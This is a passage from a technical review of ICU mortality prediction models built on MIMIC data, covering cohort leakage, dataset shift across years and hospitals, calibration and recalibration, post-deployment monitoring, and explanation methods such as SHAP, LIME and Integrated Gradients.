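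Johnson and colleagues then trained two simple models on each rebuilt cohort, without tuning. The inputs were basic summaries of the time window, such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate. Logistic regression equaled or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The team suggests that careful data extraction deserves more attention, since papers mostly describe their modeling. They add that the mismatched cohorts confound the comparison, and that many of the 28 papers predicted death only to check a model built for another purpose.

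The confounding can be large. For the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, gradient boosting scored 0.94 on the rebuilt cohort, against a published 0.86. But the benchmark's death task has 21,139 stays, all of at least 48 hours, while the rebuilt cohort has 45,493 and seems to include patients who died before hour 48. For a patient who died at hour 30, the "first 48 hours" of data extend to the moment of death. Four experiments on a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition give a fairer comparison. Gradient boosting (0.846) beat three of the four published models, one of them by 0.0004, and logistic regression (0.827) beat only one. Four experiments are not many, but they suggest that simple models perform well and that the 64% somewhat overstates how well logistic regression does.

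### Exclusions, time windows and sepsis

Some exclusion rules depend on what happened to patients later. Hug and Szolovits excluded patients who eventually became brain-dead. By default, *MIMIC-Extract* keeps only each adult's first intensive-care stay, and only if it lasted at least 12 hours and less than 10 days. Nobody knows at hour 24 which patients will still be there on day 11, so a model in use would have to make predictions for those patients too, even though its score excludes them.

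Rules about missing data can have a similar effect. Several of the 28 studies kept only patients with complete measurements, or with more than 100 words of notes. Staff measure and write more about some patients than others, so these rules change who is in the cohort. A hospital also has to treat the patients these rules exclude.

The time window also changes the task. On one cohort of 11,648 patients, the gradient boosting model of Johnson and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.91 with 24 hours of data, 0.92 with 48 hours and 0.93 with 72. More data presumably help, but a longer window also ends closer to the deaths. With data from the entire stay, as in the study by Grnarova and colleagues, the same kind of model scored 0.98, but by then the staff don't need a prediction.

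Calvert and colleagues (2016) used five hours of data starting 17 hours before each patient left the unit or died. During those hours, survivors are nearly well enough to leave and the other patients are in their last day of life, so the two groups predictably look different. Gradient boosting scored 0.93 and 0.96 on rebuilt versions of two experiments that selected data this way. A clinician could run the model at any hour, but these scores would not apply because the time of discharge or death would not yet be known.

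In *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Johnson and Mark instead took data from a random time in each patient's stay, so that the model could run at any point in a future stay. Their gradient boosting model had an AUROC of 0.920 without any information about diagnoses. A more realistic design can therefore still produce a high score, though some of the random times must have fallen shortly before a death.

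Researchers who study sepsis must also choose how to define it, because they disagree about who has it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis in intensive care. Some studies selected patients by Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. Others used diagnosis codes or their own criteria. Some studies measured time from admission to the unit, and others from the diagnosis of sepsis. Selecting patients by diagnosis code raises the timing problem again, because no one knows which patients belong to the cohort until after they are discharged.

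Two sepsis cohorts of similar size can have very different death rates. Ripoll and colleagues (2014) reported 2,002 septic patients, of whom 21.1% died. The 2017 reproduction rebuilt this cohort with 2,251 patients, of whom 39.6% died. Gradient boosting scored 0.79 on the rebuilt cohort, lower than on any other cohort in the reproduction, perhaps because patients are harder to rank by risk when nearly all of them are very ill.

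Shared pipelines remove part of this variation. *MIMIC-Extract* gives every user the same code for converting units and merging item numbers. Heart rate, for example, had a different item number (211) in the record system that the hospital used until 2008. The pipeline also treats impossible values as missing (5,402 measurements in the default cohort) and moves implausible ones to the nearest valid value (35,251 measurements). *MIMIC-Extract* reports that this step was switched off in the benchmark program by Harutyunyan and colleagues when the two were compared. To limit leakage, *MIMIC-Extract* leaves diagnosis codes out of the inputs and puts a gap between the last measurement and the outcome. Another pipeline, by Purushotham and colleagues (2018), included three features from diagnosis codes in its small set of 17.

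Users of *MIMIC-Extract* can change the minimum age, the limits on length of stay and the variables with a few keywords, so two papers that cite the same pipeline may study different patients. Researchers also have to decide whether the task matches any decision clinicians make. Even with clean code, they can still split patients at random without regard to the year of care, and a model can still rely on which tests the staff chose to order.

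### Testing on MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-IV is the easiest place to test a MIMIC-III model on new patients, because the format is familiar and the access rules are much the same. But this is not external validation, because both databases come from Beth Israel Deaconess. The same laboratory runs the blood tests, and many of the same doctors decide whom to admit and when to stop treatment.

Many patients appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that the two databases contain the same admissions for 2008 to 2012. A model trained on all of MIMIC-III and tested on all of MIMIC-IV is therefore tested on some of its training examples, which can raise its score, particularly if the model is large and has partly memorized them.

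Researchers can't remove the patients who appear in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. When the curators applied new date shifts for MIMIC-IV, they also gave every patient a new identification number (subject_id), and nobody outside can link the old numbers to the new ones. *Joint analysis of hemoglobin-to-RDW and creatinine-to-albumin ratios for mortality prediction*, a 2026 study of patients with heart failure, used both databases and reports strictly excluding the overlapping patients by subject_id, but that step can't have found them if the numbers don't correspond.

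The curators created a subset of MIMIC-III, the CareVue subset, that shares no patients with MIMIC-IV. CareVue was the record system in the hospital's intensive care units until MetaVision replaced it in 2008. The curators kept only the CareVue stays, which date from 2001 to 2008, and then removed 6,636 people who also appear in MIMIC-IV because they later returned to the hospital.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the removal took only survivors out of the subset, because patients who died could not come back. Suppose 115 of 1,000 patients died in hospital, a death rate of 11.5%. If 150 of the survivors return years later and are dropped from the data, the rate rises to 13.5% (115 out of 850), although no one's care has changed. A well-calibrated model would then appear to underestimate the risk.

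*OmniTFT* (2026) is an example of careful use. It trains a forecasting model for intensive care on MIMIC-IV alone and tests it on the CareVue subset and the multi-hospital eICU database. It calls the CareVue test a temporal external validation. That test uses different patients and a different record system, but the hospital is the same, and the model is trained on more recent care and tested on patients treated before 2008. Another option is to train on MIMIC-III and test only on MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards, using the three-year bands. This keeps the same admissions from appearing in both sets, although a patient treated in 2006 and again in 2015 would still be in both.

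A case in the review by Mazza and colleagues suggests that a model can score well on MIMIC-III and much worse on another dataset. Li and colleagues built a model to predict death within 28 days in patients with sepsis and liver injury. Its AUROC was 0.856 in internal validation and 0.880 on MIMIC-III, but 0.697 on eICU. Without the eICU test, they would have concluded that the model generalizes well.

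### One hospital in Boston

Much of the field depends on these records. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical studies, published up to August 2022, that used one of the open intensive-care databases. MIMIC-III appeared in 905 of them, or 69%, and about nine in ten studies used a single database. More than half had a corresponding author in China, far from most of the patients studied. The newer database, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital, and Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, found 1,150 publications on it from 2021 to 2024.

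Those counts include studies that didn't build a prediction model. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, looked only at machine-learning models that warn of death or another acute deterioration in intensive care, and found 572 studies published before December 2023. Only 84 of them (14.7%) included an external validation, which tests the model at a hospital whose data weren't used to build it. For models that predict death, the share was 12.5%. Of the 344 studies that used MIMIC, 67 included an external validation and 277, almost half of the 572, did not. External validation is becoming more common, rising from 7.1% of studies in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022.

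The newer review by Mazza and colleagues, which covers sepsis studies up to April 2026, found a similar pattern. Of its 75 studies, 69 used MIMIC data. External validation was reported in 27, but some of those tests, like the one on MIMIC-III above, may have used only data from Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues would not have counted a test on later patients from the same hospital as external validation. Three of the 75 studies evaluated a model prospectively. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how they analyzed their data. Some developers acknowledge the limits of their evidence. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* (2026) describes a model built only on MIMIC-IV and lists the single hospital, the lack of external validation and the lack of any prospective trial among its limitations.

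When researchers do test elsewhere, the AUROC usually falls. Rockenschaub and colleagues estimate an average drop of 0.037, with a drop of more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. They had expected a larger decline. Their estimate may be too optimistic for the 488 studies without an external test, because teams that plan such a test probably build their models with it in mind, and some of the teams that skipped it might have seen larger drops.

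The external tests rely on the same few sources. MIMIC was the training set or the test set in 67 of the 84 externally validated studies, and 36 of the 84 used no data beyond MIMIC and eICU. A team in Europe or Asia that trains a model on its own patients and tests it on MIMIC has validated it externally, but only on patients in Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that the test hospitals should match the intended use, so a model for Germany should be tested across a range of German hospitals.

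## What happens when the year, the record system or the hospital changes?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to. A hospital can cause it by installing new record software, admitting different patients or treating the same patients better. Some of these changes make a model worse at ranking patients, while others make its probabilities wrong without affecting the ranking, and so leave the AUROC unchanged.

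### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a patient's inputs and y the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient dies. The model estimates P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. If a hospital opens a trauma unit, its intensive care unit will admit more young people with injuries, but patients with the same measurements will face the same risk as before. The model may still perform poorly on the new patients because it was trained on few similar ones. Inputs can differ greatly between hospitals. *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity* (2022) trained classifiers to identify which of two hospitals a patient came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every pair. Patients in MIMIC were the easiest to distinguish from those in German hospitals, though some of the difference may come from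 how laboratories report results rather than from the patients.

In label shift, the proportion of patients with the outcome, P(y), changes, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. For example, during a winter outbreak, 30% of arrivals might have pneumonia instead of 10%, but with the same signs as usual.

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, a better treatment lowers the risk of death for patients with the same measurements. If a hospital starts moving dying patients to a hospice, the recorded risk also falls, because the usual label counts only deaths before discharge.

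A change in the base rate alone can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Of 1,000 patients at MIMIC-III's mortality of 11.5%, 115 die and 885 survive, so the alarm sounds correctly for 92 and falsely for 177, and 34% of alarms are correct. Of 1,000 patients in a unit where 2% die, it sounds correctly for 16 and falsely for 196, and about 8% are correct. The staff still respond to 212 alarms, compared with 269 before, but find far fewer patients in danger. The AUROC is the same in both units because the alarm's risk scores separate the patients who die from the survivors equally well.

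If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Odds are p/(1 − p), and each patient's new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds. Here that ratio is (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.115/0.885) = 0.157, so a patient whose predicted risk was 31% should now have a risk of 6.6%. Moving a model between hospitals rarely changes only the base rate, so developers usually estimate the correction from local patients instead.

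### The switch of record systems in 2008

Because the dates in MIMIC-III are shifted, most researchers can't train a model on patients from one year and test it on patients from a later year. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true year of care under a restricted agreement for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They studied 21,877 intensive-care stays, including only first stays of at least 36 hours by patients over 15. They used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict death in the unit (7.4% of stays) and whether the stay would last more than three days.

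The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 laboratory and bedside items, which the team prepared in four ways. The first, raw version kept every item number as a separate input. The second used principal component analysis to compress the inputs into 68 combinations. The third grouped the items automatically by matching their written descriptions to a medical vocabulary. For the fourth, the team used expert knowledge to sort the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, then converted the items in each concept to the same unit and averaged them. White blood cell count, for example, combined three item numbers from the CareVue record system with one from MetaVision.

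Nestor and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest and an LSTM on each version, and a GRU-D (a neural network designed for irregular measurements) on every version except the compressed one. They also varied the training years. They trained one set of models only on 2001 and 2002 and tested it on every later year. They trained a second set on the year before each test year, and a third on all years before the test year. For comparison, they split patients at random regardless of year, as most MIMIC-III papers do.

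The table gives the results for predicting death when the models were trained on all years before the test year. The fall is the largest drop in a model's AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year.

| Model | Mean AUROC, raw items | Mean AUROC, clinical concepts | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
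| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The raw models deteriorated rapidly in 2008, when MetaVision replaced CareVue. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A forest trained on records up to 2007 uses item 211, which is empty for a patient admitted in 2009, so the model treats her heart rate as unmeasured. Her real heart rate is in item 220045, which was empty throughout training, so the forest never learned to use it. Adding the new records to the training data each year helped, but most of the models did not recover quickly. The GRU-D began to recover after about two years of MetaVision data.

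Grouping puts both item numbers in one heart-rate column, so the software change no longer looks like a change in the patients. The automatic methods did less well. Models scored lower with principal components than with the raw items, and matching items by description helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

A random split would have hidden most of the drop in performance on future years. On raw items, the random forest scored 0.82 with a random split and averaged 0.76 on future years. With items grouped into clinical concepts, it scored 0.86 and 0.85. But the LSTM scored 0.84 and 0.77 even with clinical concepts, so grouping didn't prevent the drop for every model.

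Grouping can't correct for a change in what the staff do. For example, one item for mean arterial pressure appears in the records much more often from 2004, and that change remains in the merged column. Grouping also can't help if a new treatment changes the risk associated with a given blood pressure. Experts wrote the list of groups by hand for MIMIC, so another hospital needs its own list. Merging also loses some detail, since finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose all become "glucose".

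*Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, found that the random forest kept its expected performance through the switch only when its inputs were grouped and it was retrained on all earlier years. It also showed that the task needs little data. A forest trained on 1,982 patients from 2001 and 2002 had an AUROC of 0.744 for patients treated in 2012, and one trained on 220 patients scored 0.692. The team concluded that death may be too easy to predict for the task to separate good models from ordinary ones.

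More recent results suggest that a model's ranking of patients by risk can hold up well over time without such a switch. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2016 to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data (*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*). Its AUROC was 0.878 on held-out patients from those years, 0.900 for 2017 to 2019 and 0.896 for 2020 to 2022, although the last group was sicker and overlapped the COVID-19 pandemic.

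### Ranking patients in another hospital

The same network's performance fell more on patients from other hospitals than on later patients in Boston. On 54,696 eICU stays from 205 hospitals, its AUROC was 0.809, a drop of 0.069 from the held-out Boston patients. That is nearly twice the average drop of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found across published models. Gradient boosting did slightly better than the network in both places, with 0.819 on eICU. Logistic regression fell from about 0.87 to 0.73, so a simpler model does not necessarily transfer better. The logistic regression had inputs that marked missing variables, and eICU hospitals recorded several variables much less often (the coma score in 65% of stays, against 99% in Boston), so the weights it learned in Boston may have made its predictions worse.

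Other recent tests show losses of a similar size. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) moved mortality models between MIMIC-IV and a second hospital, EUH. Models trained at EUH lost 0.065 to 0.115 in AUROC on MIMIC-IV, and logistic regression lost the least this time. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) trained one architecture on each of three databases and tested it on all of them. The model trained on MIMIC-III lost 0.041 to 0.048 on the other two databases, while the one trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.010 to 0.018. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV share patients, so the losses between those two could be understated.

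A model's performance can vary widely between hospitals even when its average is good. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) used 50,106 stays from 46 eICU hospitals, training a logistic regression on half of the hospitals and testing it on each of the others. The model had 82 inputs, mostly from the first day. Its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation within the training hospitals and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 in the held-out hospitals, roughly centered on the cross-validation figure. Some of the spread is due to chance, since the smallest hospitals had little more than 500 stays and few deaths. Still, a hospital can't tell from a published AUROC of 0.85 where in that range its own result will fall.

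Results from Europe are more mixed. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) used two LSTMs trained on MIMIC-IV, one to predict death in intensive care and one to predict discharge from it within 48 hours. They applied both unchanged to eICU, HiRID (from Bern) and AmsterdamUMCdb, then trained models on local data. The table gives results for death models retrained from the MIMIC-IV weights and for discharge models trained from scratch.

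| Database | Death, unchanged | Death, retrained | Discharge, unchanged | Discharge, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.716 | 0.727 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.955 | 0.552 | 0.716 |
| HiRID | 0.868 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.759 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.489 | 0.974 | 0.651 | 0.823 |

The scores for predicting death are based on data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when survivors are about to go home or to a ward, so they don't measure how well the models give early warning. When Pardo and colleagues moved the window 24 hours earlier, the retrained models scored 0.824 to 0.906. The unchanged model's score of 0.942 on MIMIC-IV is also too high, because it had already trained on most of those test patients.

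In Amsterdam, the unchanged mortality model did no better than chance. Pardo and colleagues checked that variables and units matched, and they attribute the failure to a real difference in patients and measurement practice. Retraining fixed the model's performance, but it would also have done so if the two databases defined an input differently in a way the checks missed. Pardo and colleagues also cite an earlier model, by Lim and colleagues, that scored about 0.87 on the same database without local adaptation, so the failure may be due to something specific to the model they tested or its data preparation.

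The discharge model, applied unchanged, performed poorly everywhere outside Boston. Whether a patient leaves intensive care depends partly on free beds and local policy, so the probability of discharge given the same patient data, P(y | x), differs between hospitals. Compared with discharge, the risk of death depends more on the patient's physical condition and less on the hospital.

Sepsis models also perform worse when moved to new hospitals. A well-known example is the commercial Epic model, which had an AUROC of 0.63 in external validation. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 216,536 stays from HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU. A convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.676 on HiRID, while one trained on HiRID scored 0.748. On eICU, the network trained on HiRID scored 0.610, while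 one trained on eICU scored 0.702.

Tranchellini and colleagues also measured how far the inputs differed. Between MIMIC-IV and eICU, 29 of 48 variables differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum, more than in either comparison with HiRID. But only seven of those differences were medium or large, compared with 18 between MIMIC-IV and HiRID. With tens of thousands of patients, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference is the better guide. They didn't test how well models transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU, because they couldn't rule out that the two share a hospital. Any overlap probably has little effect on the eICU results above, because one hospital among about 200 contributes few of the patients.

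Hospitals also differ in when and how often they take measurements, and Pike tested the effect of this separately from that of the measured values. He trained three versions of a model on 7,762 patients in the MetaVision part of MIMIC-III. The first used mainly each variable's latest value, the second added trends and variability over 48 hours, and the third also included the timing and frequency of measurements. On later Boston patients, the AUROC rose with each addition, from 0.849 to 0.870 to 0.876. On eICU, adding trends and variability helped just as clearly (0.790 to 0.819), but adding timing and frequency did not help (0.818).

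When Pike trained on eICU instead, the timing features helped, both in eICU hospitals that had supplied no training data and in Boston. They still helped when he cut the training set to 7,762 patients. He suggests that a model trained on data from many hospitals learns which hospital habits carry information about the patient, though other differences between eICU and MIMIC could also explain the result.

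### Wrong probabilities

A model can rank patients well in a new hospital and still overestimate or underestimate their risk of death. A simple check is to divide the number of deaths by the sum of the patients' predicted risks, which is the number of deaths the model predicts. In the 2018 study, this ratio was 0.998 in cross-validation and ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 in the held-out hospitals. A ratio of 0.56 means that 56 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted. Intensive-care specialists use the same ratio to compare hospitals' quality of care, so a low value may mean that the model is wrong for that hospital, that the hospital is unusually good, or both.

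The ratio can be perfect even when the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. The calibration slope detects this. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and it equals 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Uddin and colleagues adjusted their network on Boston patients until its calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 on all the Boston test sets. On eICU the slope was 0.72, although the average predicted risk was nearly right. Gradient boosting had a better slope there (0.84), but it overestimated risk overall. The odds of death were about two-thirds of what it predicted, so a displayed risk of 31% would mean an actual risk of about 23%. The two models had almost the same AUROC but would have misled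 clinicians in different ways.

Calibration does not always get worse when ranking does. Pike's model with trends had a lower AUROC on eICU than on later Boston patients, but its calibration slope was closer to the ideal value of 1 (1.15 on eICU and 1.28 on the later Boston patients).

Some miscalibration begins in training. Deaths are rare, so developers often train the model on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, and it learns a death rate that is too high. Uddin and colleagues did this, and on eICU their unadjusted network had a Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) of 0.174, worse than the 0.105 obtained by giving every patient the average risk. Adjustment on Boston data lowered the network's score to 0.088. The retrained mortality models of Pardo and colleagues had AUROCs above 0.95 but calibration slopes between 2.78 and 3.53, so their probabilities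 needed correction even in the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Recalibration and retraining

Recalibration leaves the model as it is and corrects its output with local data. The usual form is

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the model's risk and p′ the corrected risk. The hospital fits a and b to its own patients. Changing only a moves all the risks up or down, which suits a change in the base rate, while b stretches them apart or squeezes them together. With a = −0.6 and b = 0.72, for example, a risk of 90% becomes 73% and a risk of 2% becomes 3%.

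As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. It would not have helped the mortality model in Amsterdam. The alarm threshold also has to be set again after recalibration. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports a threshold that failed to transfer from one group of patients to another, even though ranking and calibration both held up.

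Retraining changes the model itself and can improve the ranking, but it needs more patients than recalibration. Johnson and colleagues compared the two at the largest of their test hospitals, adding 200 local patients at a time. The recalibrated model from other hospitals had an AUROC of 0.849 throughout. A model trained only on local patients started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients. A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients may therefore use a worse one for years.

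A compromise is to start with the imported model and continue training it on local data. Pardo and colleagues found this more reliable for predicting death than training from scratch, which occasionally failed badly. For example, one of five runs from scratch on MIMIC-IV had an AUROC of 0.61, while the others were around 0.93. Tranchellini and colleagues found that the best method for sepsis depended on the amount of local data. With up to 8,000 stays, retraining the imported model worked best. Between 8,000 and 32,000, domain adaptation, which trains on both hospitals' data and penalizes the network for representing their patients differently, worked best. Above that, pooling the data or training locally did as well or better. They ranked the methods only by discrimination, so the top-ranked method could still need recalibration.

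Retraining a model for new conditions can also make it perform worse under the old ones. Pike deleted measurements at random from eICU records to imitate hospitals that measure less. On these thinned records, models trained on complete records no longer benefited from the timing features, but retraining on the thinned records restored the benefit. The retrained models did worse on complete records, however, especially when he had removed three-quarters of the measurements. If a hospital retrains on data from a month when a monitor was broken, it may have a worse model once the monitor is working again.

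### Monitoring

A hospital has to notice a shift before it can correct for it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) points out that most research on drift doesn't use models in operation, and examines two that were running at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For the one that predicts readmission, the team compared observed with expected readmissions every month. They used the predictions stored by the live system, so the comparison tests the model on the data it had at the time. But the hospital may not learn of patients who were readmitted elsewhere, which makes the model appear to overestimate readmissions.

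*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (2023) describes a cancer model that ran on live data for 77 days without showing clinicians its output. The model could stay in use only if its AUROC fell by no more than 0.10, both overall and in each patient group the team checked. This rule would catch a failure as large as the one in 2008, but it is lenient. Uddin and colleagues' network would have passed on eICU, where its AUROC fell by 0.069, even though its calibration slope was 0.72. Useful limits would also cover calibration and the share of alarms that are correct.

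*PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends setting the limits in advance and finding the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy. In intensive care, for example, a model's performance may decline because heart rate has a new item number. The hospital should then repair the mapping, because recalibration would only adjust the output of a model that is missing an input. The checklist also recommends repeating every pre-deployment test after an update. In the United States, a developer can describe planned updates in a "predetermined change control plan", which can remove the need for a new application to the Food and Drug Administration for each one.

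### When the model changes the outcome

All of these checks compare predictions with patients' outcomes, so a model that helps staff save lives can look to a monitoring team as if it is getting worse. Take the alarm from the base-rate example, which flags 92 of the 115 patients who would die under usual care. Suppose the staff respond to half of the alarms with an extra treatment that saves half of the patients who would otherwise have died. This saves 23 people, so the records now contain 92 deaths, of which the alarm flagged 69. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, and the share of alarms that appear correct falls from 34% to 26%. If its predicted risks were right for usual care, observed deaths are now 80% of expected deaths.

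Recalibration, the obvious repair, could harm patients. It would lower the predicted risks of patients like those whom treatment had saved, so some would fall below the alarm threshold and staff might no longer treat them. Retraining on the new records has the same problem, because the saved patients appear there as survivors with alarming measurements.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) studies this problem by simulation, starting with a published model whose AUROC was 0.86. It varies how often an alert leads to extra treatment and how often the treatment works. It also describes four situations, ordered from easiest to most difficult. In the first, the treatment is introduced with the model, so nobody received it before. In the second, the treatment already existed and the model only makes it more common. In the third, some patients who would once have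 received the treatment no longer do. In the fourth, new guidelines or other software also prompt treatment, even for patients without an alert.

A hospital needs to know how many flagged patients would have died without the alert, but no record contains that number. Causal methods can estimate it from comparable untreated patients, provided that the records show why clinicians treated some patients and not others. Silencing a random share of alerts would give a cleaner comparison, but a hospital that believes its alerts save lives will find that hard to justify.

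## How do explanation methods work on intensive-care records?

The explanation for a predicted risk is usually a set of attributions, one number per input. Different methods can produce different attributions for the same patient and model. Most methods change some inputs and measure how the prediction changes. Whoever applies them must therefore decide how to represent a missing heart rate or lactate value, and hospital records rarely contain an obvious choice.

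### Shapley values for two signs

A hypothetical model has only two inputs, low blood pressure and high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood, often because tissues get too little oxygen). It gives a 10% risk of death to a patient with neither sign, 20% with low blood pressure only, 30% with high lactate only and 60% with both. For a patient with both signs, the attributions for the two signs have to add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

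If lactate comes first, it adds 20 points and blood pressure then adds 30. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 and lactate then adds 40. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a payoff among players, is the average over all the orders. Lactate gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and blood pressure gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20, which sum to 50. For any number of inputs, the formula is

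φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Now suppose the reference patient already has high lactate. The starting risk is 30%, lactate gets 0 points because it is high in both patients, and blood pressure gets 30 points. The model and the patient are the same, but lactate, which had the largest bar on the chart, no longer has one. An attribution describes the difference between this patient and a baseline, so a clinician who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret it.

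An attribution also describes the model's behavior rather than the causes of the patient's outcome. Lactate's 30 points measure how much the model's output depends on the lactate entry in the record. Lowering the lactate might not save the patient, because it may be high as a result of the failing circulation that is killing her.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies this idea to prediction models. Its baseline is the average prediction over a set of patients. A clinician might see a chart that starts at an average risk of 12%, shows red bars for inputs that raise the risk and blue bars for inputs that lower it, and ends at her patient's 31%. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The baseline and attributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets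 zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and analysts can define a "missing" input in more than one way.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of input i is simply φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). If each extra heartbeat per minute adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death and the average rate is 86, a rate of 112 contributes 26 × 0.02 = 0.52. For other models, the number of sets of inputs to consider doubles with every added input and reaches 131,072 with 17 inputs, so Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, tries only a sample of them and estimates the values by regression.

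### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also uses regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the assumption that even a complicated model is roughly linear close to one patient. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, switching off a random selection of inputs in each, and runs the model on every copy. It gives each copy z a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real record x and σ sets how fast the weight fades. It then fits a linear model g that minimizes

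Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

using no more than a fixed number of inputs so that people can read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

The size of both bars depends on σ, a setting that clinicians never see. The model with two signs allows only four copies. If all four have equal weight, the regression gives lactate 30 points and blood pressure 20, as before. But it starts from 5%, so it reaches 55% instead of the model's 60%. If σ is so small that the copy with neither sign has almost no weight, lactate gets 40 points, blood pressure gets 30, and the starting risk is −10%.

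Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this regression return Shapley values. For a copy with k of the M inputs switched on, the weight is (M − 1)/[C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when all the inputs are off or all are on, so the regression must match the baseline in the first case and the model's prediction in the second. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't guarantee either match.

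Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on one patient can give different charts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in the fit. Programming mistakes can also make explanations wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that, during development, reading the obvious entry in LIME's output reversed the sign of every explanation. An automatic test now checks for this error on a model whose output is known to rise with one input. A hospital could run the same test before it shows anyone a chart.

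### Integrated Gradients

A neural network allows a more direct approach, because software can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes as each input changes. The gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading. If the predicted risk levels off once lactate passes 10, the gradient for lactate is zero for a patient with a lactate of 14, even though lactate produced most of her predicted risk.

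Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the patient x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of input i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, every input moves at once in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's values. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

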